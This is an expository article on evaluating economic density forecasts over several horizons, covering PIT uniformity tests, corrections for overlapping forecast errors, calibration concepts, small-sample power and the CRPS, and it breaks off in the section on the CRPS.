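# Evaluating density forecasts over several horizons: PIT uniformity tests, the CRPS and lower-tail quantile scores

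## Density forecasts and what makes them hard to judge

A density forecast is a full probability distribution for a quantity not yet observed, such as next year's GDP growth, tomorrow's wind speed at a power station or the value of a portfolio in a month. A point forecast is a single number. Weather services, central banks and financial risk managers all produce density forecasts. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, date distributional forecasting at central banks to the late 1960s. They reproduce an example from the Tealbook, the briefing that Federal Reserve staff write before each meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates. In December 2018 the staff put a 5 percent probability on four-quarter GDP growth falling more than 1.7 percentage points below their central forecast, and another 5 percent on growth exceeding it by more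 than 1.9 points.

Statisticians mostly judge such forecasts in one of three ways once the outcomes are known. They check whether outcomes spread evenly over the forecast distributions, using probability integral transforms (PITs). They average a score for the whole distribution, usually the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Where bad outcomes matter most, they score a single low quantile. Each method needs many forecasts and outcomes, but economic records are short. Forecasts several quarters ahead provide even less independent information, because neighbouring forecasts cover overlapping periods and their errors are correlated.

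### Densities, distribution functions and quantiles

A distribution can take several equivalent forms. The density is a curve, and the area under it between two values is the probability that the outcome lands between them. The cumulative distribution function, F(x), gives the probability of an outcome at or below x. The quantile function inverts this function by giving the value for a chosen probability, so the outcome falls below the 10% quantile with probability 0.1. Growth-at-risk is economists' term for a low quantile of forecast GDP growth, often the 5% or 10% quantile.

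Two hypothetical forecasts of annual GDP growth are both normal distributions with a mean of 2 percent. Forecast A has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and forecast B has a standard deviation of 2. They are identical as point forecasts, so any difference in their merit has to come from the spread. The probability of negative growth is 2.3 percent under A and 15.9 percent under B, and the 10% quantile is 0.72 percent under A and −0.56 percent under B. The example has two possible outcomes, an ordinary year with growth of 2.5 percent and a recession with growth of −1 percent.

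Neither outcome can settle which forecast was right. Growth of 2.5 percent is unremarkable under both. Growth of −1 percent would be very unlikely under A but still possible, and it would be unlikely under B too. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) describe a setting in which, each period, nature picks a distribution, the forecaster picks another, and the outcome is one random draw from nature's. Nobody sees nature's distribution, even afterwards, so the evaluator has only a series of paired forecasts and outcomes.

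A series of forecasts can be checked for calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and the frequencies with which outcomes occur. If a forecaster is calibrated, growth should fall below the 10% quantile in about a tenth of the years. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, in *Verification*, define calibration for the whole distribution. A forecast is calibrated if the outcome cannot be distinguished from a random draw from the forecast distribution. Sharpness is how concentrated that distribution is. It doesn't depend on the outcome, so A is sharper than B even before the year begins. Gneiting and his co-authors recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can narrow a distribution. Sharpness still matters, because a forecaster who issues the same historical distribution of growth every year may be well calibrated but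 give no warning of any particular recession.

### Records, and errors in reading them

The series has to be out-of-sample, meaning the forecaster could not have used the outcomes when making the forecasts. Few models have a long history of live use, so researchers usually reconstruct one. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, forecast the twelve months of 1985 from models selected and estimated only on data through December 1984, then moved the date forward and estimated everything again. Econometricians call this a pseudo-out-of-sample exercise, partly because the researcher already knows the outcomes when choosing which models to try. It is also because statistical offices revise GDP for years, so a researcher who downloads today's figures gives the model better numbers than any forecaster had at the time. *Forecasting in the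 Fog* (2026) checks for this by running each model on both real-time and revised data.

Even a clean record can mislead by chance. A statistical test's size is how often it rejects a true hypothesis, and its power is how often it rejects a false one. For example, a test might reject the hypothesis that A is the correct distribution every year if growth is negative in at least two of 15 independent years. This happens 4.5 percent of the time if A is correct (the size) and 71 percent of the time if B is correct (the power against B). Rejecting A after a single negative year would raise the power to 93 percent, but it would also raise the size to 29 percent. B's standard deviation is double A's, which is a large difference. With more similar forecasts, 15 years would give much less power.

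### Horizons and kinds of growth

The horizon, h, is the number of periods between a forecast and the outcome it concerns. There are two standard ways to forecast more than one period ahead. An iterated forecast applies a one-period-ahead model repeatedly, treating each prediction as data for the next. In the simplest autoregression, Y(t+1) = ρY(t) + ε(t+1), the iterated forecast for two periods ahead is ρ times ρY(t), and for h periods ahead it is ρ^h Y(t). A direct forecast comes from a separate regression for each horizon, of the value h periods ahead on today's data.

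The iterated method estimates its parameters more precisely, but if the one-period model is wrong, it carries the error forward. Marcellino and his co-authors compared the two methods on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, at horizons of 3 to 24 months. Iterated point forecasts usually had smaller squared errors, and their advantage grew with the horizon. Direct forecasts were more accurate for wages, prices and money, but only against iterated models with few lags. By contrast, *Forecasting in small open emerging economies Evidence from Thailand* (2025) found that direct forecasts of Thai inflation were little better than a simple autoregression one and three months ahead but clearly better at six and twelve, though an iterated factor model did best where a few common forces drove the economy. Neither method is better in general, and *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for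 Multi-period Forecasting Problems* reaches the same conclusion.

An iterated model can simulate whole paths, so it also describes how errors at different horizons move together. Direct density forecasts lack this information because they are separate distributions for each horizon. Mogliani and Odendahl (2024), in *Density forecast transformations*, consider a forecaster who has direct densities for quarterly growth and needs a density for annual growth.

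"Growth for the year" is ambiguous. Quarterly growth compares a quarter with the one before. Year-on-year growth compares it with the same quarter a year earlier, and is approximately the sum of four quarterly rates. Annual-average growth compares the average level of GDP in one calendar year with the average in the previous year. It is approximately the average of four year-on-year rates, which share most of their quarters, so it is approximately a weighted sum of seven quarterly rates, with weights of 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Suppose GDP grows by 0.5 percent in every quarter of one year, shrinks by 1 percent in each of the next two quarters, and then grows by 0.5 percent in each of the two after that. In the final quarter, quarterly growth is 0.5 percent and year-on-year growth is −1 percent, while annual-average growth for the second year is about −0.6 percent. At the end of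 the first year, a forecaster already has three of the seven quarterly rates in the annual average, so part of that forecast is calculated from known data.

Cross-horizon dependence determines how wide the annual distribution should be. Suppose four direct forecasts each give quarterly growth a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Year-on-year growth is the sum of the four quarters, so its mean is 2. If the quarterly errors are independent, their variances add up to 1, and the result is forecast A. If the errors are perfectly correlated, their standard deviations add up to 2, and the result is forecast B. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair of quarters gives a standard deviation of about 1.6. The four direct forecasts don't determine which of these is correct. In the US growth densities that Mogliani and Odendahl worked with, the rank correlation between adjacent quarters was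 about 0.5 to 0.6, and a forecaster who assumed independence would have made the tails too thin.

### Overlapping errors

Dependence also arises between forecasts with the same horizon but different dates of issue, whether they are direct or iterated. Consider a forecaster who predicts growth over the next four quarters, and does so every quarter. Let u stand for the quarterly shock, the part of growth that nobody could foresee. The error of the forecast issued in quarter t is

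e(t) = u(t+1) + u(t+2) + u(t+3) + u(t+4),

and the error of the next one is

e(t+1) = u(t+2) + u(t+3) + u(t+4) + u(t+5).

The two errors share three of their four shocks. If the shocks are independent and each has variance σ², then each error has variance 4σ² and the two have covariance 3σ², so their correlation is 0.75. The correlation falls to 0.5 for forecasts two quarters apart, 0.25 for three, and zero for four or more. A large shock in one quarter therefore enters four consecutive errors, so four bad misses in a row may come from a single event.

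The overlap changes how much an average tells us. With n independent errors, each of variance V, the average error has variance V/n. With the overlap it is approximately

(V/n) × [1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25)] = 4V/n.

For 60 quarters the exact multiple is about 3.9, so the 60 forecasts carry roughly as much information as 15 independent ones. Quarterly forecasts over those fifteen years are therefore hardly better than annual ones for estimating the average error. Hjalmarsson (2006), in *Inference in Long-Horizon Regressions*, derives a correction of the same magnitude for regressions that predict returns over long horizons, which is to divide the ordinary t-statistic by the square root of the horizon. At a horizon of four this halves the t-statistic, which is consistent with a fourfold variance.

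Someone who ignores the overlap will compute a standard error about half as large as it should be. A test of whether the average error is zero, designed to reject a true hypothesis 5 percent of the time, will then reject it about a third of the time.

The figure of 15 applies to the average error, and other averages lose fewer effective observations. If the shocks are normal, the squared errors have correlations of about 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06 at lags of one, two and three quarters, and 60 quarters are equivalent to about 22 independent observations for judging the size of the errors. For scores, the effective number depends on the score and the pair of forecasts. These calculations also make the favourable assumption that the shocks are independent. If a model misjudges the trend for several years, its errors stay correlated well beyond three quarters and the effective number is lower.

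### Estimating the long-run variance

Since the correlations are unknown in practice, econometricians estimate them from the record. They use the long-run variance, which is the ordinary variance plus twice the sum of the covariances between values one period apart, two periods apart, and so on. Dividing it by n gives the variance of the average. Estimators of the long-run variance are called HAC (heteroskedasticity- and autocorrelation-consistent) because in large samples they remain valid when the spread of the errors changes over time and when neighbouring errors are correlated. The margin of error widens when values resemble their predecessors. The same calculation applies to the difference between two forecasts' scores. These differences are usually positively autocorrelated in macroeconomic studies, according to *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026), so allowing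 for autocorrelation weakens the evidence for the better performer.

This is hard because the sum has infinitely many terms and the record is finite. The most common estimator, due to Newey and West, gives linearly declining weights to the covariances and stops at a chosen lag. For errors that overlap over h periods, a natural choice is lag h − 1, which *Forecasting in the Fog* uses. But the declining weights then leave out part of the overlap. In the four-quarter example the weights are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and even with the true correlations the estimated multiple is 2.75 instead of 4. The standard error is then 17 percent too small, and a nominal 5 percent test has a size of about 10 percent.

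Simulations show the same fault at larger sample sizes. Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *HAR Inference*, ran nominal 5 percent tests of a regression coefficient on artificial series of 200 observations. With the five lags given by the textbook rule, the tests rejected a true hypothesis 11.4 percent of the time under moderate persistence and 18 percent under strong persistence. The paper's own rule, which uses 19 lags and larger critical values, lowered these rates to 7.9 and 10.8 percent. For 60 observations, it gives 11 lags, compared with 3 under the textbook rule.

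More lags reduce power because each extra covariance is another noisy estimate. In one of their examples, again with 200 observations, a version that uses every available lag loses up to 23 percentage points of power compared with an ideal test that knows the true long-run variance, while the textbook version loses 3. *ForeComp* (2026) describes a software package for forecast comparisons that offers several estimators for this reason. The weights, cut-off and critical values together determine how a test behaves in a small sample. The problem is worse at long horizons, where there are more covariances to estimate and fewer separate episodes to estimate them from. Some records are too short for any of these choices to help. When Mogliani and Odendahl turned quarterly US growth densities into annual ones for 2002 to 2015, they had 14 forecasts to evaluate, which they judged too few for a formal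 test.

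## What a uniform PIT does and does not establish

The probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome is the probability the forecast gave to that value or anything lower. If F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and y is the outcome, the PIT is z = F(y). Growth of 2.5 percent has a PIT of 0.691 under forecast A and 0.599 under forecast B. For growth of −1 percent, the PITs are 0.001 and 0.067. The transform puts every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, so an evaluator can pool forecasts whose centre, spread and shape change from year to year.

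### The theorem and the histogram

If a continuous forecast is correct, its PIT is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. To see why, let Y be a random outcome whose distribution function F is continuous and strictly increasing. For any r between 0 and 1,

P(F(Y) ≤ r) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(r)) = F(F⁻¹(r)) = r,

which is the distribution function of a uniform variable. A forecast with a lump of probability at a single value needs an adjustment, because F jumps there. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, use the standard one, which picks a random point within the jump. For a forecast that consists of m simulated values, the rank of the outcome among them does the same job, and a correct forecast makes all m + 1 ranks equally likely.

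Now suppose the outcome comes from a different distribution, G. The same steps give P(z ≤ r) = G(F⁻¹(r)). The density of the PIT at r is therefore the true density divided by the forecast density, both evaluated at the forecast's r quantile (Wu and Griffin, 2026, *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*). A histogram of PITs is tall where the forecasts assigned too little probability and short where they assigned too much.

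Forecasts A and B illustrate the usual shapes of the PIT histogram when a forecast is wrong. If a forecaster issues A every year but B is correct, 26 percent of PITs fall below 0.1 and 26 percent above 0.9, so the histogram is U-shaped because the forecasts are too narrow. If the forecaster issues B and A is correct, only 0.5 percent fall in each end bin, and the histogram has a hump in the middle. Bias produces a slope, so if growth has A's standard deviation but a mean of 1 instead of 2, 39 percent of the PITs under A fall below 0.1 and 1 percent above 0.9.

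A PIT histogram describes an average over the record. A forecaster whose mean is one point too high in half the years and one point too low in the other half will find 20 percent of PITs in each end bin. The histogram then looks like that of a forecast with too little spread, although only the mean was wrong.

Bumps in a PIT histogram can also arise by chance. With 60 independent forecasts and ten bins, each bin should hold six PITs on average, with a 95 percent binomial band from 2 to 11. That band applies to each bin separately, and the probability that at least one of the ten bins falls outside it is roughly a quarter, even if every forecast is correct.

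### Uniformity and independence

*Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998) made PITs a standard tool in econometrics. Diebold and his co-authors assumed that each forecast user chooses an action to minimise expected loss. No ranking of wrong forecasts suits every user, because users with different loss functions may disagree about which forecast is better. But every user would do at least as well with the correct distribution as with any other, so they proposed testing whether forecasts are correct.

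If one-period-ahead forecasts use all past outcomes and every forecast is correct, the PITs are uniform and independent of one another. The proof starts from the joint density of the outcomes, which is a product of one-period densities, each conditional on the past. Changing variables from outcomes to PITs divides each of these densities by the corresponding forecast density. If the forecasts are correct, every ratio equals 1, so the joint density of the PITs is 1 everywhere, which is the density of independent uniform variables.

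Independence is a separate requirement, and PITs can be uniform without meeting it. Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 returns from a GARCH process, a model in which large movements tend to follow large movements. They estimated the overall distribution of returns from the first half and used it as the forecast for every period in the second half. The histogram of the 4,000 PITs was almost perfectly flat, but the squared deviations of the PITs from their mean were strongly autocorrelated, because the forecast was too narrow in turbulent periods and too wide in calm ones. Diebold and colleagues therefore recommended plotting the autocorrelations of the PITs and of their powers alongside the histogram.

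At longer horizons, even a correct forecaster has dependent PITs, because the errors overlap. In the four-quarter example with normal shocks, correct forecasts issued one, two and three quarters apart have PIT correlations of 0.73, 0.48 and 0.24. Each PIT is still uniform, since the theorem applies to each forecast separately. At horizon h, each PIT is also independent of all the PITs at least h periods earlier. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) define calibration at horizon h as uniformity of each PIT given those earlier PITs, so dependence at shorter lags is not evidence against a forecaster.

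### Tests that use the distribution function

Formal tests of uniformity mostly start from the share of PITs at or below each level,

F̂(r) = (1/n) × (number of PITs ≤ r),

which should be close to r. *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics* (2026) presents the three classical tests as different ways of measuring the gap between the two:

- Kolmogorov–Smirnov: √n × max |F̂(r) − r|
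- Cramér–von Mises: n ∫ (F̂(r) − r)² dr
- Anderson–Darling: n ∫ (F̂(r) − r)² / (r(1 − r)) dr

The maximum and the integrals run over all r from 0 to 1. In large samples the 5 percent critical values are 1.36, 0.461 and 2.49.

All three tests can detect any lasting departure from uniformity if the record is long enough, but they differ in where they are sensitive. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is weak in the tails because it uses the same threshold at every level, although the variance of F̂(r), r(1 − r)/n, is largest in the middle and shrinks towards the ends. With 60 forecasts the critical gap is 0.176, so at r = 0.1 the test rejects only if at least 17 PITs lie at or below that level, compared with an expected six for a correct forecast. A one-sided test that counts outcomes below the 10% quantile would reject at 11. If the forecast's lower tail is too fat, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test cannot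 reject at r = 0.1, because the gap there is at most 0.1 even if no outcome falls below the quantile.

The Cramér–von Mises test adds up squared gaps, so it responds to moderate errors over a wide range of levels. The Anderson–Darling test divides each squared gap by r(1 − r), which gives a gap at 0.1 nearly three times the weight of an equal gap at 0.5. It is usually the best of the three at detecting errors in the tails. However, a PIT of exactly 0 or 1 makes the statistic infinite, and a forecast made of simulated values can easily produce such a PIT.

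The usual critical values assume independent PITs. In the four-quarter example, overlap makes the variance of F̂(0.5) about three times as large as under independence, so the standard tests reject correct forecasts too often. One remedy is to split the record into h series of forecasts that are h periods apart, test each series separately and divide the significance level by h. For 60 quarterly forecasts at a horizon of four, this leaves four tests with 15 observations each, run at the 1.25 percent level. The method is valid but has little power. The standard tests also make no allowance for estimated parameters in the forecast distributions.

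### Tests that use moments

Berkowitz's test of 2001 first converts each PIT to a normal scale, x(t) = Φ⁻¹(z(t)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the forecast is normal, x is just the forecast error divided by the forecast standard deviation. Growth of −1 percent gives x = −3 under A and −1.5 under B. The evaluator then fits the autoregression

x(t) − μ = ρ(x(t−1) − μ) + ε(t),

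where ε has variance σ². Correct one-step forecasts imply μ = 0, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0. With L for the log-likelihood and hats for estimates, the joint statistic is

LR3 = −2[L(0, 1, 0) − L(μ̂, σ̂², ρ̂)],

which has a 5 percent critical value of 7.81 from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A companion statistic, LR1, tests ρ = 0 alone. *Portfolio selection with exogenous and endogenous transaction costs* (2025) applies both to distributions estimated from option prices.

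Berkowitz's test has only three parameters to estimate, so it has good power in short records against bias, wrong spread and first-order autocorrelation. It misses errors that do not affect those three features. *Evaluating the Calibration of Multi-Step-Ahead Density Forecasts Using Raw Moments* contrasts it with tests based on skewness and kurtosis, which describe asymmetry and heavy tails. The constant forecast in the GARCH simulation would pass Berkowitz's test, since its x values have the right mean and variance and no linear autocorrelation.

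At horizons beyond one step, ρ is not zero even for a correct forecaster. An evaluator can leave ρ free and test only the mean and variance, but the autoregression is still misspecified because overlapping h-step errors follow a moving average of order h − 1. The chi-squared critical values are also not adjusted for parameter estimation.

Knüppel (2015), in *Evaluating the Calibration of Multi-Step-Ahead Density Forecasts Using Raw Moments*, designed a test for longer horizons. He objected that earlier approaches needed critical values computed afresh for each dataset, threw away information or had the wrong size even in very large samples. The test rescales each PIT to have mean 0 and variance 1 under uniformity, s = √12 × (z − 0.5). The averages of s, s², s³ and s⁴ should then be close to 0, 1, 0 and 1.8. Collect the four differences between the averages and these values in a vector d,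 and let Ω be the long-run covariance matrix of the four powers. The statistic is

n × d′ Ω̂⁻¹ d,

and the evaluator compares it with a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom.

The first moment detects bias and the second detects wrong spread. If a forecaster issues A when B is correct, the average of s² is 1.77 instead of 1; in the reverse case it is 0.38. The third and fourth moments respond to asymmetry and to finer errors of shape. The estimate of Ω accounts for serial dependence, but the test does not check forecasts for dependence, so the constant GARCH forecast would pass this test too. The test's weak point is estimating Ω, because the matrix has ten distinct entries, each a long-run variance or covariance that is hard to estimate from 60 observations. The formula treats the PITs as data and does not correct for estimated parameters.

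### Estimated parameters

A correct model can give a wrong density forecast when its parameters are estimated. Suppose growth is normal with a variance of 1, and a forecaster who knows this estimates the mean from the last two observations. Error in the estimated mean raises the variance of the forecast errors to 1.5. If the forecaster ignores this and reports a variance of 1, about 15 percent of PITs fall below 0.1 and another 15 percent above 0.9. Whether a test should reject depends on whether the evaluator wants to judge the model or the forecasts it produced.

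In *Alternative Tests for Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities*, a draft of an article published in 2019, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2016) test whether the density forecast is correct as issued, with its parameters estimated from a rolling window of fixed length. Estimation error is therefore part of what they test. Earlier work mostly tested the model at the parameter values that estimation would reach with unlimited data, which requires a correction for estimation error or a bootstrap.

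Rossi and Sekhposyan use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises statistics. For one-step forecasts the usual large-sample distributions apply, and the evaluator can also simulate critical values for the exact number of forecasts. To carry out the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test graphically, the evaluator plots F̂(r), the empirical distribution function of the PITs, against the 45-degree line and rejects uniformity if the plot leaves a band around that line. The band covers all levels jointly, unlike the bin-by-bin bands on a histogram. Rossi and Sekhposyan also supply critical values for part of the distribution, such as r from 0 to 0.25, which are useful when only the lower tail matters.

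For longer horizons, they use the Newey–West estimator to estimate how the indicators 1{z(t) ≤ r} covary across levels and dates. They then draw normal variables with that covariance and take the critical values from the simulated statistics. This allows for overlap, but error in the estimated covariance carries over to the critical values. The method also assumes a fixed rolling estimation window. *Momentum Informed Inflation-at-Risk* (2024) plots these bands for models estimated on an expanding window and describes them as general guidance only.

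Errors in different periods can also offset each other in a full-record test. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2013), in *Conditional Predictive Density Evaluation in the Presence of Instabilities*, test whether PITs are uniform at every date. For each level and each possible break date, they take the gap between the share of PITs at or below that level and the level itself. They square this gap over the whole record and add a second squared term, which is large if the gap before the break differs from the gap over the whole record. The test statistic is the largest such sum. The test allows for serial dependence and corrects for estimated parameters, but its drawback is that it searches over many break dates in what may be a short record.

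Uniformity tests can also mislead when risk managers compute PITs from past data instead of a formula. Banks often compare today's return with those of, say, the previous 252 trading days. Lis (2026), in *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform*, shows that a shared reference sample of n observations adds its own sampling error to that of the m outcomes under test. The standard deviation of F̂(r) − r is then proportional to √(1/m + 1/n) instead of √(1/m). When m and n are equal, a nominal 5 percent Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects a correct procedure about 31 percent of the time. With rolling reference windows, the test instead rejects a correct procedure too rarely, because each outcome joins the reference sample for later ones, which makes the PITs dependent and spreads them too evenly.

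### Dependence-aware tests from 2026

Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, avoid estimating the dependence altogether. They compute many separate p-values and combine them with the formula

T = (1/n) Σ tan((0.5 − p(i))π).

Each term has a Cauchy distribution if its p-value is uniform. The tails are so heavy that correlation between the terms has little effect on the probability of a very large T. The global p-value is approximately the probability that a Cauchy variable exceeds T.

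Three proposed tests compute p-values from the PITs in different ways. POT-C compares the i-th smallest PIT with its beta distribution, and PRIT-C compares the number of PITs below a level with a binomial distribution. PIET-C uses the PITs one at a time, and each p-value is twice the distance from the PIT to the nearer of 0 and 1. The tests were built for leave-one-out checks, where an analyst refits a model without each observation in turn. Dependence in that setting makes the PITs too regular, so tests that assume independence reject too rarely.

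The PITs of overlapping forecasts cluster, so counts below a level vary more than a binomial distribution allows, and the individual p-values in POT-C and PRIT-C are wrong even before the tests combine them. Only PIET-C starts from p-values that remain valid under overlap, but it responds mainly to isolated extremes. In a record of 14 forecasts, one year of −1 percent growth under forecast A adds 8.4 to T, which gives a global p-value of about 0.04 if the other terms cancel out. A forecast that is much too wide produces few extreme PITs, so PIET-C has almost no power against it.

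Grob and colleagues address a different kind of dependence, between the data and the decision to test. An analyst who reruns a test every quarter until it rejects will eventually reject many calibrated forecasters. They instead use e-values, which are non-negative numbers with an expected value of at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. An e-value is like the payoff from a one-dollar bet against the forecaster. For one-step forecasts, the analyst multiplies successive e-values, which is like reinvesting the winnings. If the analyst rejects calibration when the product reaches 20, the probability of ever rejecting a calibrated forecaster is at most 5 percent, however often they check.

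For a longer horizon of h periods, the method keeps h separate products, each using forecasts h periods apart, and averages the highest value that each has reached so far. The threshold rises by a factor of e × log(h), where e is Euler's number, so at a horizon of four it is about 75 instead of 20. The bets determine which departures the method detects. The method takes the forecasts as issued and does not treat estimated parameters separately.

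### Poor forecasts with uniform PITs

The main objection to PIT tests is that some poor forecasts pass them. Gneiting and his co-authors showed this in 2007 with a simulation. Each period, the simulation draws a new μ from N(0, 1), where N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and then draws the outcome from N(μ, 1). The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ, 1). A climatological forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes and always issues N(0, 2). The PITs of this uninformative forecast are exactly uniform. They are also independent, because μ is drawn afresh each period, so testing for independence cannot distinguish it from the ideal forecast either.

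Another forecaster, based on an example by Thomas Hamill, is wrong every time. This forecaster picks with equal probability from N(μ + 0.5, 1), N(μ − 0.5, 1) and N(μ, 1.69). Under these three forecasts, the outcome falls below the 10% quantile with probabilities of 21.7, 3.7 and 4.8 percent, which average 10.1 percent. The errors cancel almost as well at other levels, and in a simulation of 10,000 forecasts the histogram was essentially flat. Because of such cases, Gneiting and his co-authors also look at sharpness.

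Mitchell and Wallis replied in 2011 that the example is unrealistic for time series. Economic variables usually depend on their own past, and a forecaster who ignores this dependence produces PITs that are also dependent over time. Mitchell and Wallis required PITs to be independent as well as uniform, which they called complete calibration. In an example with autocorrelated outcomes, they showed that standard tests and comparisons of log scores, which are based on the forecast density at the outcome, could distinguish the ideal forecast from its competitors. They saw no need for a separate sharpness criterion.

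Checking PITs for autocorrelation can expose an uninformative forecast at one step, but is much less reliable at long horizons. Suppose a quarterly series has an autocorrelation of 0.8, and a forecaster issues its long-run distribution every quarter. PITs one quarter apart then have a correlation of 0.79. With 60 one-step forecasts, the 95 percent band around zero is about ±0.25, so the fault is obvious. At a horizon of four quarters, even correct forecasts have correlated PITs at lags of one to three, so only correlation at lags of four or more is evidence of a fault. The correlation at lag four is 0.39, and the overlap between forecast periods widens the band to about ±0.40. The check therefore misses the same uninformative forecast about half the time.

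Even complete calibration does not mean that a forecaster used all the available information. In one of Strähl and Ziegel's examples, the variance of the outcome changes from case to case. One forecaster knows the variance and issues a normal distribution, while another knows only how the variance is distributed and issues a heavier-tailed t-distribution. Both make the best possible use of what they know and both have uniform PITs, so PITs alone cannot show that the first forecaster is better informed.

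### Auto-calibration and tail calibration

Hamill's forecaster fails a stricter requirement, auto-calibration. A forecast is auto-calibrated if, across all the occasions on which the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2023), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, explain that a user should take such a forecast as it stands, because no shift or rescaling based on the forecast itself could improve it. Auto-calibration implies uniform PITs, since PITs that are uniform for every issued distribution are also uniform overall, but uniform PITs do not imply auto-calibration. In Hamill's example, 4.8 percent of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile when the stated variance is 1.69, and 12.7 percent do when it is 1. Auto-calibration does not rule out uninformative forecasts, however, because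 the climatological forecaster is auto-calibrated.

Auto-calibration is hard to test because a forecaster may never issue the same distribution twice. Knüppel and colleagues therefore test its implications. One of their tests checks whether the average difference between a forecast's score and the score expected if the forecast were correct is zero. With the log score and a normal forecast, the difference is (x² − 1)/2, where x is the standardised error. Its mean is 1.5 if a forecaster issues A when B is correct, which is easy to detect. For Hamill's forecaster the mean is only 0.015, because the errors cancel again when averaged over all forecasts. Bröcker (2022), in *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, still conditions on the forecast, by accumulating deviations from calibration across forecast values. The largest deviation has a known limiting distribution,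 but only for one-step forecasts.

Stricter calibration tests need more data. Strähl and Ziegel simulated an existing test of cross-calibration, which requires a forecaster's probabilities to be right whatever a rival predicts. With two forecasters of a yes-or-no event and five probability ranges each, the test must check 25 combinations. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities passed 11 percent of the time after 10,000 periods and 85 percent after a million.

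Tail calibration applies to extreme outcomes and has two requirements for a low threshold c. The number of outcomes below c should match the sum of the forecast probabilities F(c). For outcomes y below c, the ratio F(y)/F(c) should be uniformly distributed, so that the forecasts also describe how severe those outcomes are. The formal definition requires both to hold in the limit as c moves further into the tail. Auto-calibrated forecasts satisfy it under mild conditions, but uniform PITs are not enough. Hamill's forecaster gives outcomes below −4 an average probability of 0.49 percent, but they occur only 0.23 percent of the time, and the mismatch grows for lower thresholds. Few economic records contain enough extreme outcomes to test tail calibration.

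### How little fourteen forecasts can show

The shortage is severe even at the 10% quantile. Mogliani and Odendahl had 14 annual forecasts. If the forecasts were independent, which is a generous assumption, and their 10% quantiles were correct, the number of outcomes below those quantiles would have a binomial distribution with 14 trials and probability 0.1, and its expected value would be 1.4. The probability of three or more such outcomes would be 15.8%, and of four or more 4.4%, so an exact one-sided test at the 5% level would reject only if there were at least four.

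Now let the true probability be 20 percent, twice what the forecaster stated. The chance of four or more is

1 − (0.044 + 0.154 + 0.250 + 0.250) = 0.30,

where the terms in brackets are the probabilities of zero, one, two and three. The test therefore misses a doubling of tail risk 70 percent of the time. Raising the power to 80 percent would take between 70 and 80 independent forecasts, or as many years of annual ones. Errors in the other direction are harder still to find. If the stated 10 percent is correct, no outcomes at all fall below the quantile in 23 percent of 14-year records. The record would have to reach 29 years before an empty tail became significant at the 5 percent level.

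Tests that use the whole distribution can detect an error much more often, provided the error affects the whole distribution. If a forecaster issues A for 14 years when B is correct, counting outcomes below the 10% quantile detects the problem 52 percent of the time. A test based on the sum of the squared standardised errors detects it 97 percent of the time, because every outcome is informative about the spread. But rejecting the spread does not show that the lower tail in particular was wrong. If a forecast is wrong only in that tail, the outcomes elsewhere add almost nothing, and the evaluator must again rely on the few outcomes that fall in the tail.

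## How the CRPS scores a whole distribution

PIT tests can show that a forecaster is wrong, but they can't rank two forecasters who both pass. A scoring rule can, because it turns each forecast and its outcome into one number, which the evaluator averages over the record. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's distribution function F with the one that a forecaster would have issued knowing the outcome y. That ideal function is a step, equal to 0 below y and 1 from y upwards. The score is the integrated squared gap between the two,

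CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at or below x and 0 otherwise, and the integral runs over all x. Lower scores are better. The gap is a difference between probabilities, so the CRPS has the same units as the outcome, which for growth are percentage points.

### Propriety

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters who believe the distribution is G cannot improve their expected score by reporting something else. It is strictly proper if any other report makes the expected score worse. Some natural scores are not proper, such as the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast. A forecaster who believes B and reports it expects a score of 2.26, but could lower this to 1.60 by reporting 2 percent with certainty.

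The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with finite means. To prove this, suppose the outcome Y comes from G and fix a threshold x. The indicator 1{Y ≤ x} equals 1 with probability G(x), so its mean is G(x) and its variance is G(x)(1 − G(x)). Its expected squared distance from F(x) is the squared difference in means plus the variance:

E(F(x) − 1{Y ≤ x})² = (F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)).

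Integrating over x gives

E CRPS(F, Y) = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx.

The first integral is the expected excess score, which is zero only if F = G. The forecaster cannot affect the second integral. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2016) lists this excess score with its counterparts for other scores.

The excess is the same if F and G swap places. Issuing A when B is correct raises the expected score from 1.128 to 1.220, and issuing B when A is correct raises it from 0.564 to 0.656, an increase of 0.092 in both cases.

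### Absolute error and the normal formula

The CRPS can also be written in terms of distances. If X and X′ are independent draws from F, then

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

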